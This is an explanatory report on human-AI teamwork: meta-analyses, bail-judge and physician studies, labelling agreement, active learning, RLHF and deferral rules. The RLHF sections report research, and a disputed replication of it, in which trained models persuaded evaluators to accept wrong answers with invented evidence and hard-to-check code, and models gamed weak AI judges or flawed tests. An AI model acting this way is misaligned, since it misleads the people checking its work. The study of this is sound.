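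The order in which the clinician and the AI work can also create overlap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked a customised version of GPT-4 to analyse cases independently, either before or after the clinician gave an opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer. An AI that has seen the clinician's answer may therefore repeat the clinician's mistake, even when asked to work independently.

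All of this also applies to AI reviewers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had AI models review each other's medical advice. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, and the researchers suggest that different models make partly different errors. The gains depended on a strong model being the final reviewer. An organisation should therefore compare a human reviewer with a second AI system and with no reviewer.

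### Augmentation without synergy in 106 experiments

A single trial can't show how often people and AI achieve synergy. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several set-ups, so the analysis covers 370 effects.

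The experiments measured different outcomes, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers combined them using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, so a g of zero means no difference.

On average, the experiments found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about three-quarters of people without it. The experiments found no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

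The average combines two opposite results. Combining people with the AI worked better than using either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than using the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these figures mostly describe arrangements with a human reviewer.

One set of experiments illustrates the split particularly well because it changed the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

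| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 birds, the AI made 27 errors, and the final score was 17 points higher than the AI's. The participants must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by four points, so for every 100 reviews the participants must have changed at least four of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors.

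Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, probably can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. Another reason for the split is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly overrule.

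Results also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g of −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but the 34 effects were too few to rule out zero. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

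The average may not apply to a particular workplace. Results varied enormously, and the researchers attribute nearly all the variation to real differences between experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because it assumes that the organisation already knows whether the person or the AI is better. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither can do alone. Publication bias is less likely to explain the negative result, since journals would presumably prefer studies in which people and AI did well together.

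### The update on generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that choose a label. Generative AI might work better with people because it can discuss a case and draft an answer. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined this in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely new set of studies. They included only peer-reviewed experiments in English in which people worked with generative AI, which gave them 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

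As in the 2024 results, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The second g is further below zero than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference doesn't show that synergy has become harder to achieve.

The second figure uses only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, because the rest came without a score for the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of this evidence therefore can't show whether a person improves on the AI. A buyer who reads that "professionals with AI outperform professionals without it" should ask how the AI performed alone. The 54 experiments may also differ from the others in ways that affect the result. When the researchers removed eight of them with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically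 significant.

People gained more from AI when it was better than they were, as in the earlier analysis. They also gained more when it explained its answers, although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. Dividing a task into parts for the person and parts for the AI was associated with better results on both measures. These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

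The update also calls for some caution because AI agents searched for papers, judged which to include and extracted the numbers, with little human involvement. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company do the same. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and admit that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent human standard.

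Another reason for caution about the augmentation estimate is that smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. A standard correction did not change the estimate, but that does not fully remove the concern. The researchers found no significant sign of this problem in the synergy estimate.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

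Experiments usually last about an hour and have no consequences for anyone, but bail hearings offer evidence from real work. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge decided. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct.

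Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

It is difficult to check whether a judge was right to jail a defendant despite a recommendation to release, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit the offence the judge feared. The researchers dealt with this in three steps.

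1. They used the fact that the court's shift system assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so that different judges saw similar people.
2. For each level of risk, they looked at how misconduct changed between stricter judges and more lenient ones, and extended that trend to a judge who releases everyone up to that level. This gave an estimate of misconduct if the algorithm alone had decided.
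3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the threshold that would release the same share of defendants. A judge who was simply more lenient than the algorithm's designers would therefore not look less skilled.

The overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90/10 split in the journal version, published in 2025.

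These figures depend on the second step. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They tried several other ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct, with similar results. Judges might also have pursued aims that the law did not allow, but separate analyses by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge gave similar results too.

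A court that wanted to let only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm would struggle to identify them, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise. The better judges had about as much experience as the others, and similar demographics and politics. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues also summarise research on other professions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overruled recommendations ended up with worse recruits. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. But an override is not in itself evidence of a mistake. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication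 guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

### Trials of physicians with AI

Medicine has the most direct comparisons of professionals alone, AI alone and the two together. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to Everett and colleagues, it made no significant difference, and physicians with GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. The median score was 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suspected that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting the model.

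That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and later researchers have found ways to get better results from them. Everett and colleagues reused the same cases but replaced the plain chat window with a structured process. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both analyses. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first.

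The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results. Either way, the clinicians with AI scored no higher than the AI alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study is good evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, and it can't rule out a small loss or gain compared with the AI alone. When the AI gave the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

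The process may explain why these clinicians benefited when those in the earlier trial did not. But the two trials had different participants and graders, so only a direct comparison within one trial could confirm this.

Wu and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.4. They gave 101 American generalist physicians written cases based on real requests to specialists for advice. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans written with AI were better than plans written without it, but the physicians still scored below leading models alone. Those who used the chat exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and many left appropriate recommendations from its replies out of their plans.

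However, the errors were complementary. If the physicians had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and the model as they had used it. Synergy was therefore possible, but the physicians did not achieve it. It may be easier to achieve with a management plan than with a diagnosis. In the researchers' tests of AI models, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and two incomplete lists can be merged, whereas a yes-or-no decision requires somebody to decide who is right. This might help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found better results for creating things than for choosing between options.

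The scoring may have favoured the AI somewhat. The researchers built the list of possible actions from the suggestions of eight AI models, although specialists then rated every item. An automated grader marked the plans and often treated an action as missing if the writer had only implied it. Busy physicians who don't write down routine counselling could lose points for plans that would work well in practice.

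In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 62.3% of consultations without an AI assistant and 74.6% with one. The doctor's first choice was right in 47.8% without the assistant and 57% with it, but this difference was inconclusive. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison favours the assistant. The researchers' affiliations also include the company that makes it.

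### The reply that people have more context at work

One objection to such tests is that they take away the extra information that makes people useful. A doctor on a ward can see that the patient is more breathless than yesterday, and she may know that he doesn't take his tablets. In most experiments, she reads the same text as the AI, so she can contribute only her judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that the set-ups researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

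Some evidence supports the objection. Angelova and colleagues cite 2023 research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. Such information can raise the catch rate, much as a legal database helps a person spot an invented citation.

But additional information can also raise the false-override rate, by giving a reviewer more reasons to depart from a right answer. The bail judges had much information that the algorithm did not use, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and warnings from court officers. To find out whether it helped, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the information that both the judges and the original algorithm had. If a judge's additional information is useful,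 she should do better than this imitation of herself. The better judges did, but the others did worse than their imitations, which suggests that the additional information mostly added noise to their decisions.

The researchers identified some of the noise in the weaker judges' decisions. These judges gave too much weight to an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, who stressed mental health, drug use and money. Both groups had access to the same kinds of information but used it differently.

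Bail is an imperfect test of the objection. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who examines a patient learns much more. The study refutes the general claim that people make better decisions than an algorithm when they know more than it does, but it leaves open whether a particular doctor would make better decisions.

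The objection is also weaker for some jobs than for others. The specialists who answered the original requests behind Wu and colleagues' cases worked from electronic records without seeing the patient, so a written test resembles their job fairly closely. In a live consultation, the AI may depend on the person for its information. The only input to the assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested was what the doctor and patient said, so if the doctor didn't ask about chest pain, the assistant would probably lack that information. Comparing the doctor with "the AI alone" makes little sense in this case, because she contributes to the AI's accuracy before she reviews anything.

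*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) bears on the related reply that people take more care when the consequences are real. It covers bail judges who were about to face a competitive election. Just before the vote, the judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often, and soon afterwards they returned to their previous behaviour. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public pressure altered how often the judges agreed with the algorithm without making them noticeably better at knowing when to agree.

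People at work face incentives that laboratory experiments leave out, and these don't always favour accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the judge's own incentives. A judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong, whatever she knows about the defendant.

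An organisation that relies on its staff's knowledge of context should be able to name the facts that staff have and the AI lacks. If those facts are already in a file, the organisation can give them to the AI and test whether the reviewer still improves the result. If the reviewer can learn them only in person, for example by being in the room with a patient, she can contribute information that the AI cannot get without her.

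## People as teachers: labels, corrections and preferences

People can teach an AI system by labelling examples, correcting its outputs or choosing the better of two answers. For example, a doctor who notices that a patient is more breathless than yesterday can correct the system's output for that patient. If the hospital records what she noticed and trains the system on it, she may also help other patients. Training spreads people's mistakes too, so the organisation has to check their labels, corrections and preferences first.

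### Instructions first, then two labels for each case

Suppose an insurer wants a system that recognises complaints among customer emails. If the only instruction is "Mark the complaints", labellers may not know how to label an email that says "I waited three weeks, but your staff were lovely". Written instructions should define a complaint, give examples of emails that do and don't count, and explain what to do in doubtful cases. They should also match what the insurer wants to predict, because careful labelling can't fix a model trained to predict the wrong thing.

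Two people then label the same small batch without seeing each other's answers. *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, did this before selecting publications for its review. Two researchers screened the same 23 records, agreed on 21 (91%) and resolved the other two before starting on the rest.

A second label is worth its cost when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of the other. Out of 100 emails, on average, both will label 81 correctly, they will disagree on 18, and both will get one wrong. A third labeller of the same standard can settle the 18 disagreements and will get about two wrong. This reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% but takes 218 labels instead of 100.

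### Measuring agreement

Two people who label at random will still agree on many cases. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. Here is how the insurer's two labellers classified 100 emails.

| | B: complaint | B: not a complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: complaint | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A: not a complaint | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 emails, or 75%. To find the agreement expected by chance, keep each person's totals but suppose that they distributed their answers at random. Both would say "complaint" in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of cases and both would say "not a complaint" in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, which makes 50%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

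κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

The labellers' agreement is therefore halfway between chance and perfect. Educative, a company that sells programming courses, advises revising the task or the guidelines when kappa falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong label would do.

Kappa matters most when one answer is rare, because two people who reject nearly everything will usually agree by chance. The 91% agreement on the 23 records could therefore give very different kappas. If the two researchers had both included 11 records, both excluded 10 and each included one that the other rejected, kappa would be 0.83. If they had both included only one record and both excluded 20, with the same two disagreements, it would be 0.45.

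The table also shows how the labellers disagreed. Only labeller A chose "complaint" in 15 cases, and only B did in 10, so neither was much stricter than the other. If A had been the one choosing "complaint" in all 25 disagreements, kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.53, but the cause would have been more obvious. A and B would probably be reading the definition differently, and one more sentence in the instructions might fix that.

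Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that the labels were right. Two labellers who both mistake sarcasm for praise will give sarcastic emails the same wrong label.

### Carelessness, ignorance and real ambiguity

A manager who suspects that a low kappa comes from careless labelling can check by giving the labellers some of the same cases again a week later, without showing them their earlier answers. A careless labeller will often change her answer to the one everybody else gave. If several careful people keep disagreeing about the same email, the email or the definition is ambiguous.

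Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used test questions as another check. They hired online workers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes such as mistrust and the influence of family. In a pilot with 15 people, agreement was low to medium, which is unsurprising because the labels depend on interpretation. The researchers chose the few judgements on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed, and included two of them in each worker's batch as test questions. Workers failed 11.6% of these. Failing one probably means the worker misread the task or stopped paying attention, but a worker who disagrees with the majority on a harder excerpt may have a good reason.

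A third cause is missing knowledge, which is easy to mistake for carelessness. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Every question had a right answer, and the rules were on the screen. For one table, only 21% of people answered correctly, because the answer depended on knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. If five such people had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 7% of the time. The study also offered half the participants a 75-pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but the pattern fits people who were trying but lacked the knowledge.

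These causes need different remedies. An organisation can retrain or replace a careless labeller, and it can send cases that need special knowledge to an expert. When a case is truly ambiguous, someone with authority may decide it. The insurer, for example, is entitled to rule that a polite grumble counts as a complaint. But if the question is whether a remark is offensive, a senior reviewer's ruling hides a disagreement that will reappear when the public uses the system. It may be better to keep the individual votes, so that the model learns that three people in five took offence.

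### Letting the system choose what people label

After settling the disputes, the insurer can train its first model. It may have 200,000 unlabelled emails left and money for 2,000 more labels. Active learning is a method for choosing which ones to buy:

1. Train the model on the cases that people have labelled so far.
2. Run it on the unlabelled cases and score how uncertain it is about each.
3. Ask people to label the most uncertain ones.
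4. Add the new labels and return to step 1, until the money runs out or accuracy on a separate test set stops rising.

In theory, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If a single unknown cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 separates two classes, labelling the midpoint of the range where it could lie halves that range. Ten such labels narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale, while labelling random points would take roughly a thousand labels to do the same. The MIT lecture *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives error rates that shrink like 2⁻ⁿ with active selection and 1/*n* with random selection, where *n* is the number of labels. According to the lecture, active selection is harder in practice, partly because retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so developers select examples in batches.

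In practice the savings are more modest. *Comparison of active learning algorithms in classifying head computed tomography reports* tested the method on 3,728 reports of head scans, which people had already sorted into five levels of importance. The researchers put 2,385 reports in a pool, hid their labels, and revealed the labels 25 at a time. Choosing reports by uncertainty cut the number of labels needed by 15.4% to 40.5% compared with random choice. The advantage held while the training set contained fewer than 1,800 reports. Two other methods, which chose reports by their distance from one another, did worse than random choice.

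The definition of uncertainty also mattered. Suppose the model gives one report probabilities of 50%, 45%, 3%, 1% and 1% for the five levels, and another report 45%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The "least confidence" rule picks the second report, because its top probability is lower. "Margin sampling" picks the first, because its top two answers are nearly tied. Margin sampling was among the two best methods in the study, perhaps because a label that settles a near tie gives the model more information about where one level ends and the next begins.

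Reducing the number of labels may not reduce the work by the same proportion. *Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI* points out that outlining a tumour throughout a three-dimensional scan and labelling a single slice both count as one query, although the first takes far more effort. People are also likely to take longer over the cases that confuse a model, so an organisation should time its labellers before it budgets for a 40% reduction.

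Active learning can also give no benefit. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested it on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide variety of selection methods failed to beat random choice. The methods kept selecting groups of questions that the models couldn't learn from, such as those that required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, because the models stayed uncertain about them even after receiving labels. Removing some of these questions from the pool made active learning considerably more efficient.

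Wrong labels cause a related problem. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea to testing, by choosing the most informative cases to label to estimate a model's error. Selection models that needed little compute generally worked well but failed in one instance, which the researchers traced to a large number of incorrect labels in the dataset. A likely reason is that mislabelled cases look surprising, so a method that selects surprising cases will pick them.

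Uncertainty sampling selects cases using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it passes over those the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the insurer's model labels every sarcastic email as praise with high confidence, no labeller will see one. Reserving perhaps a fifth of the labelling budget for randomly chosen cases would give people a chance to find such errors and would also show how the model performs on ordinary email.

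### From comparisons to a reward

Labels suit questions with short answers better than open-ended tasks such as a chatbot's reply to a grieving customer, where no single reply is correct. People find it easier to say which of two replies is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train the model.

First, a person sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and chooses one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that the scores predict people's choices:

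P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point more and 95% if A scores three points more. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. During training, each human choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. When A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, and training adjusts the scores more in the second case.

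In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of answer and may score very different ones inaccurately. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that adjusts the chatbot without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

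The single score hides real ambiguity, as a majority vote does. If half the raters want short replies and half want long ones, the two kinds get equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about length.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people also stop giving feedback earlier than the name suggests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the correctness that developers want, the approval that people with limited time give, and the reward model's prediction of that approval. Asking people to score every answer during optimisation would cost too much, so the algorithm maximises only the predicted approval. Raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident or long answers, can pass into the reward model, and optimisation will then favour answers that exploit them.

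### What now stands in for human raters

Developers have two main substitutes for human comparisons. One is a language model that picks the better answer, sometimes by following a written set of principles, as Anthropic described in 2022. The other is an automatic check. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported in January 2025 that it rewarded its R1 model for maths answers that matched the known solution and for programs that passed tests. People still write the principles, solutions and tests, but they no longer judge each pair of answers. The large companies disclose little about the mix they use, so outsiders can't tell how many human comparisons remain.

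An automatic check is only as good as its answer key. The flawed programming tests that OpenAI found rewarded flawed programs in benchmarks and would do the same in training. AI judges also have weaknesses, which a developer can miss by looking only at their verdicts. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with DPO, using various AI judges in place of people. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their earlier versions even though their scores on standard ability tests fell by more than ten points.

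The same experiments tested active learning for preferences, choosing the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and then the pairs of answers that the model itself rated furthest apart. Active selection did not produce meaningfully better win rates than random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model from losing ability in some runs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers already vary enough for a random sample to teach it most of what it can learn. They tested one selection method on models of at most seven billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the leading systems, which are far larger.

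Choosing examples carefully can still help when an AI teacher writes complete examples instead of giving preferences. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a larger model wrote training examples for a smaller student model. Random selection needed between 1.3 and 2 times as many examples to match the best method that took the student's current state into account. Simple uncertainty sampling did about as well as asking a language model to score the candidates, and often better. An organisation that wants to use active learning should therefore run random selection alongside it for the first few batches. The comparison costs little and will show whether active learning helps.

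### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could unintentionally teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

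People approved more of the model's answers after its training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but the answers were hardly more correct. The next table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
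| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people noticed 59% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 35% afterwards. They used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the drop was not due to less effort. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests that the students wrote. Rewarding actual correctness instead made the model more accurate, and it misled people far less often.

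The study became a standard citation for the danger of training on approval, but its evidence is weaker than it looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had cut off most of each passage. They estimated, using GPT-4o's judgement, that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

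They then repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, but it did not gain reward while losing accuracy, as the older model had. Part of the original effect may therefore be due to the older model. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept the general risk, and say that it has already appeared in products whose developers optimised for users' feedback.

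The replication failed, so the large increases in the table are a poor guide to ordinary training, but the original study's faulty set-up resembles some real ones. Its first author told Chandna and colleagues that the missing passages reflected earlier work in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. If the insurer asks raters to compare answers about a policy without giving them the policy, they too can reward only answers that sound right.

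Raters and the reward model should both have the document that settles the question, and raters need enough time to read it. After each round of training, experts without a time limit should check a random sample of answers, and the organisation should record their verdicts separately from the raters' approval. If approval rises from 80% to 90% while correctness stays at 70%, the training has made wrong answers more acceptable to raters, and more comparisons of the same kind will probably make the problem worse.

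### Retraining on reviewed outputs

Once a system is in use, its reviewers' daily corrections can provide training data without extra labeling work. Suppose a system labels 1,000 emails and gets 100 wrong. The reviewers fix 40 of those errors but make 10 correct labels wrong. That leaves 100 − 40 + 10 = 70 wrong labels, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. This helps the customers who wrote the emails, but the corrections need a closer look before they are used for training.

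| What the reviewer did | Labels | Of which wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left the system's label alone | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Changed it | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

Sixty of the 70 wrong labels are the system's own errors, which a person has now approved, in many cases because they look right to people. Retraining a model on these labels teaches it to repeat the same mistakes. The 50 changed labels have a higher error rate, with one in five wrong. An organisation that retrains only on corrections, believing them to be the valuable part, would be using the less accurate data. Paying a second person to check the 50 relabelled emails would cost little.

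Reviewed labels also distort testing. The reviewers changed 50 labels, so the original system agrees with the reviewed set on 950 of the 1,000 emails. Anyone who uses that set as an answer key will measure 95% accuracy for a system that is right 90% of the time.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with real people. Some of their workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, before choosing their own, but the suggestions didn't save them time. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority vote of five workers, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the right themes that a model finds with the share of its themes that are right. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions.

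More labellers would not have solved the problem, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Without suggestions, the five workers unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 38% when the screen highlighted the themes in advance. A researcher who took agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the influenced labels, which would also have changed her findings. With suggestions written under each excerpt, the theme of deciding about vaccination based on data went from 4 excerpts to 19. Because the task depends on interpretation, nobody can prove that 4 is right, but 19 partly measures GPT-4's opinion, so it is no use for judging GPT-4.

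Review also changes the mix of errors. Beck and colleagues told their participants that the emissions figures came from an AI system, although the researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the figures with misspelt digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. At these rates, if a system made equal numbers of digit and rule errors, about 79% of the errors left after review would be rule errors. The data used to retrain the model would then contain few of the original digit errors but most of the rule errors.

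The form of the correction also matters. Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, because they also made fewer unnecessary changes. However, this difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. For retraining, a typed figure has the advantage that it can serve as a label, while a rejection alone only rules out one answer.

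Each time the organisation repeats the cycle, the system's outputs shape its next training set. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that learn from data containing their own earlier outputs, and found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. It also showed that the amplification has an upper limit if the model stays well calibrated, for instance if it applies a label about as often as the label occurs in the data. A model that always gives the most likely answer lacks this protection. If 60% of a certain kind of email are complaints, and the model labels every email of that kind a complaint, then more than 60% will be labelled complaints in the next training set unless reviewers catch all the mistakes.

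An organisation can still learn from its reviewers if it stores the system's original output next to each decision and records whether the reviewer checked the case or only let it pass. A second person should confirm the changed labels. The organisation also needs a random sample of cases that people label without seeing the system's answer. The insurer might set aside 300 emails a month for this and keep some of them out of training. Before replacing the old model with a retrained one, it should test both on those held-back emails and switch only if the new model makes fewer errors, including on the kinds of email that reviewers tend to get wrong.

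## Deciding which cases go to a person

An insurer whose AI system decides 1,000 small claims a day may not have the staff to check them all. It can pass some claims from the AI to a person to decide, which is called deferral, and it can choose those claims in four basic ways.

| Claims that go to a person | What the insurer misses |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | The savings from automation; reviewers also spoil some right answers |
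| Those the AI is uncertain about | Errors the AI makes with high confidence |
| Those with high stakes | Small errors that add up, and claims that only looked unimportant |
| A random sample | Nearly all the errors, because most fall outside the sample |

Suppose the AI gets 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain about five of those errors, so reviewing it would help few of that day's customers, but the insurer could use it to estimate roughly how often the AI is wrong overall. A reviewer who sees only uncertain claims may correct 60 errors without knowing how many remain in the claims that went out unreviewed.

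Choosing cases by their stakes works only if someone recognises the stakes before the review. A claim for a dented bumper may look trivial until someone learns that the driver has a neck injury.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

Let *C* be the cost of a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the probability that the person decides correctly, and *p* the probability that the AI does. If the AI decides, errors cost (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If the person decides, the insurer pays *c* for her time and (1 − *h*)*C* for her errors. Deferring is cheaper when:

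*c* + (1 − *h*)*C* < (1 − *p*)*C*

Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* < *h* − *c*/*C*

If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the person is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Deferring a claim to the person then costs $70 on average. Letting the AI decide costs $100 on average if it has a 90% chance of being right, but only $30 if it has a 97% chance.

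Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version of this rule without a review cost, which is to defer when the AI is no more likely to be right than the expert. They trace the idea to Chow (1970), where declining to answer has a fixed cost. In the insurer's case, that cost is 7% of the cost of an error (2% for the review and 5% for the person's mistakes), which again gives a threshold of 93%.

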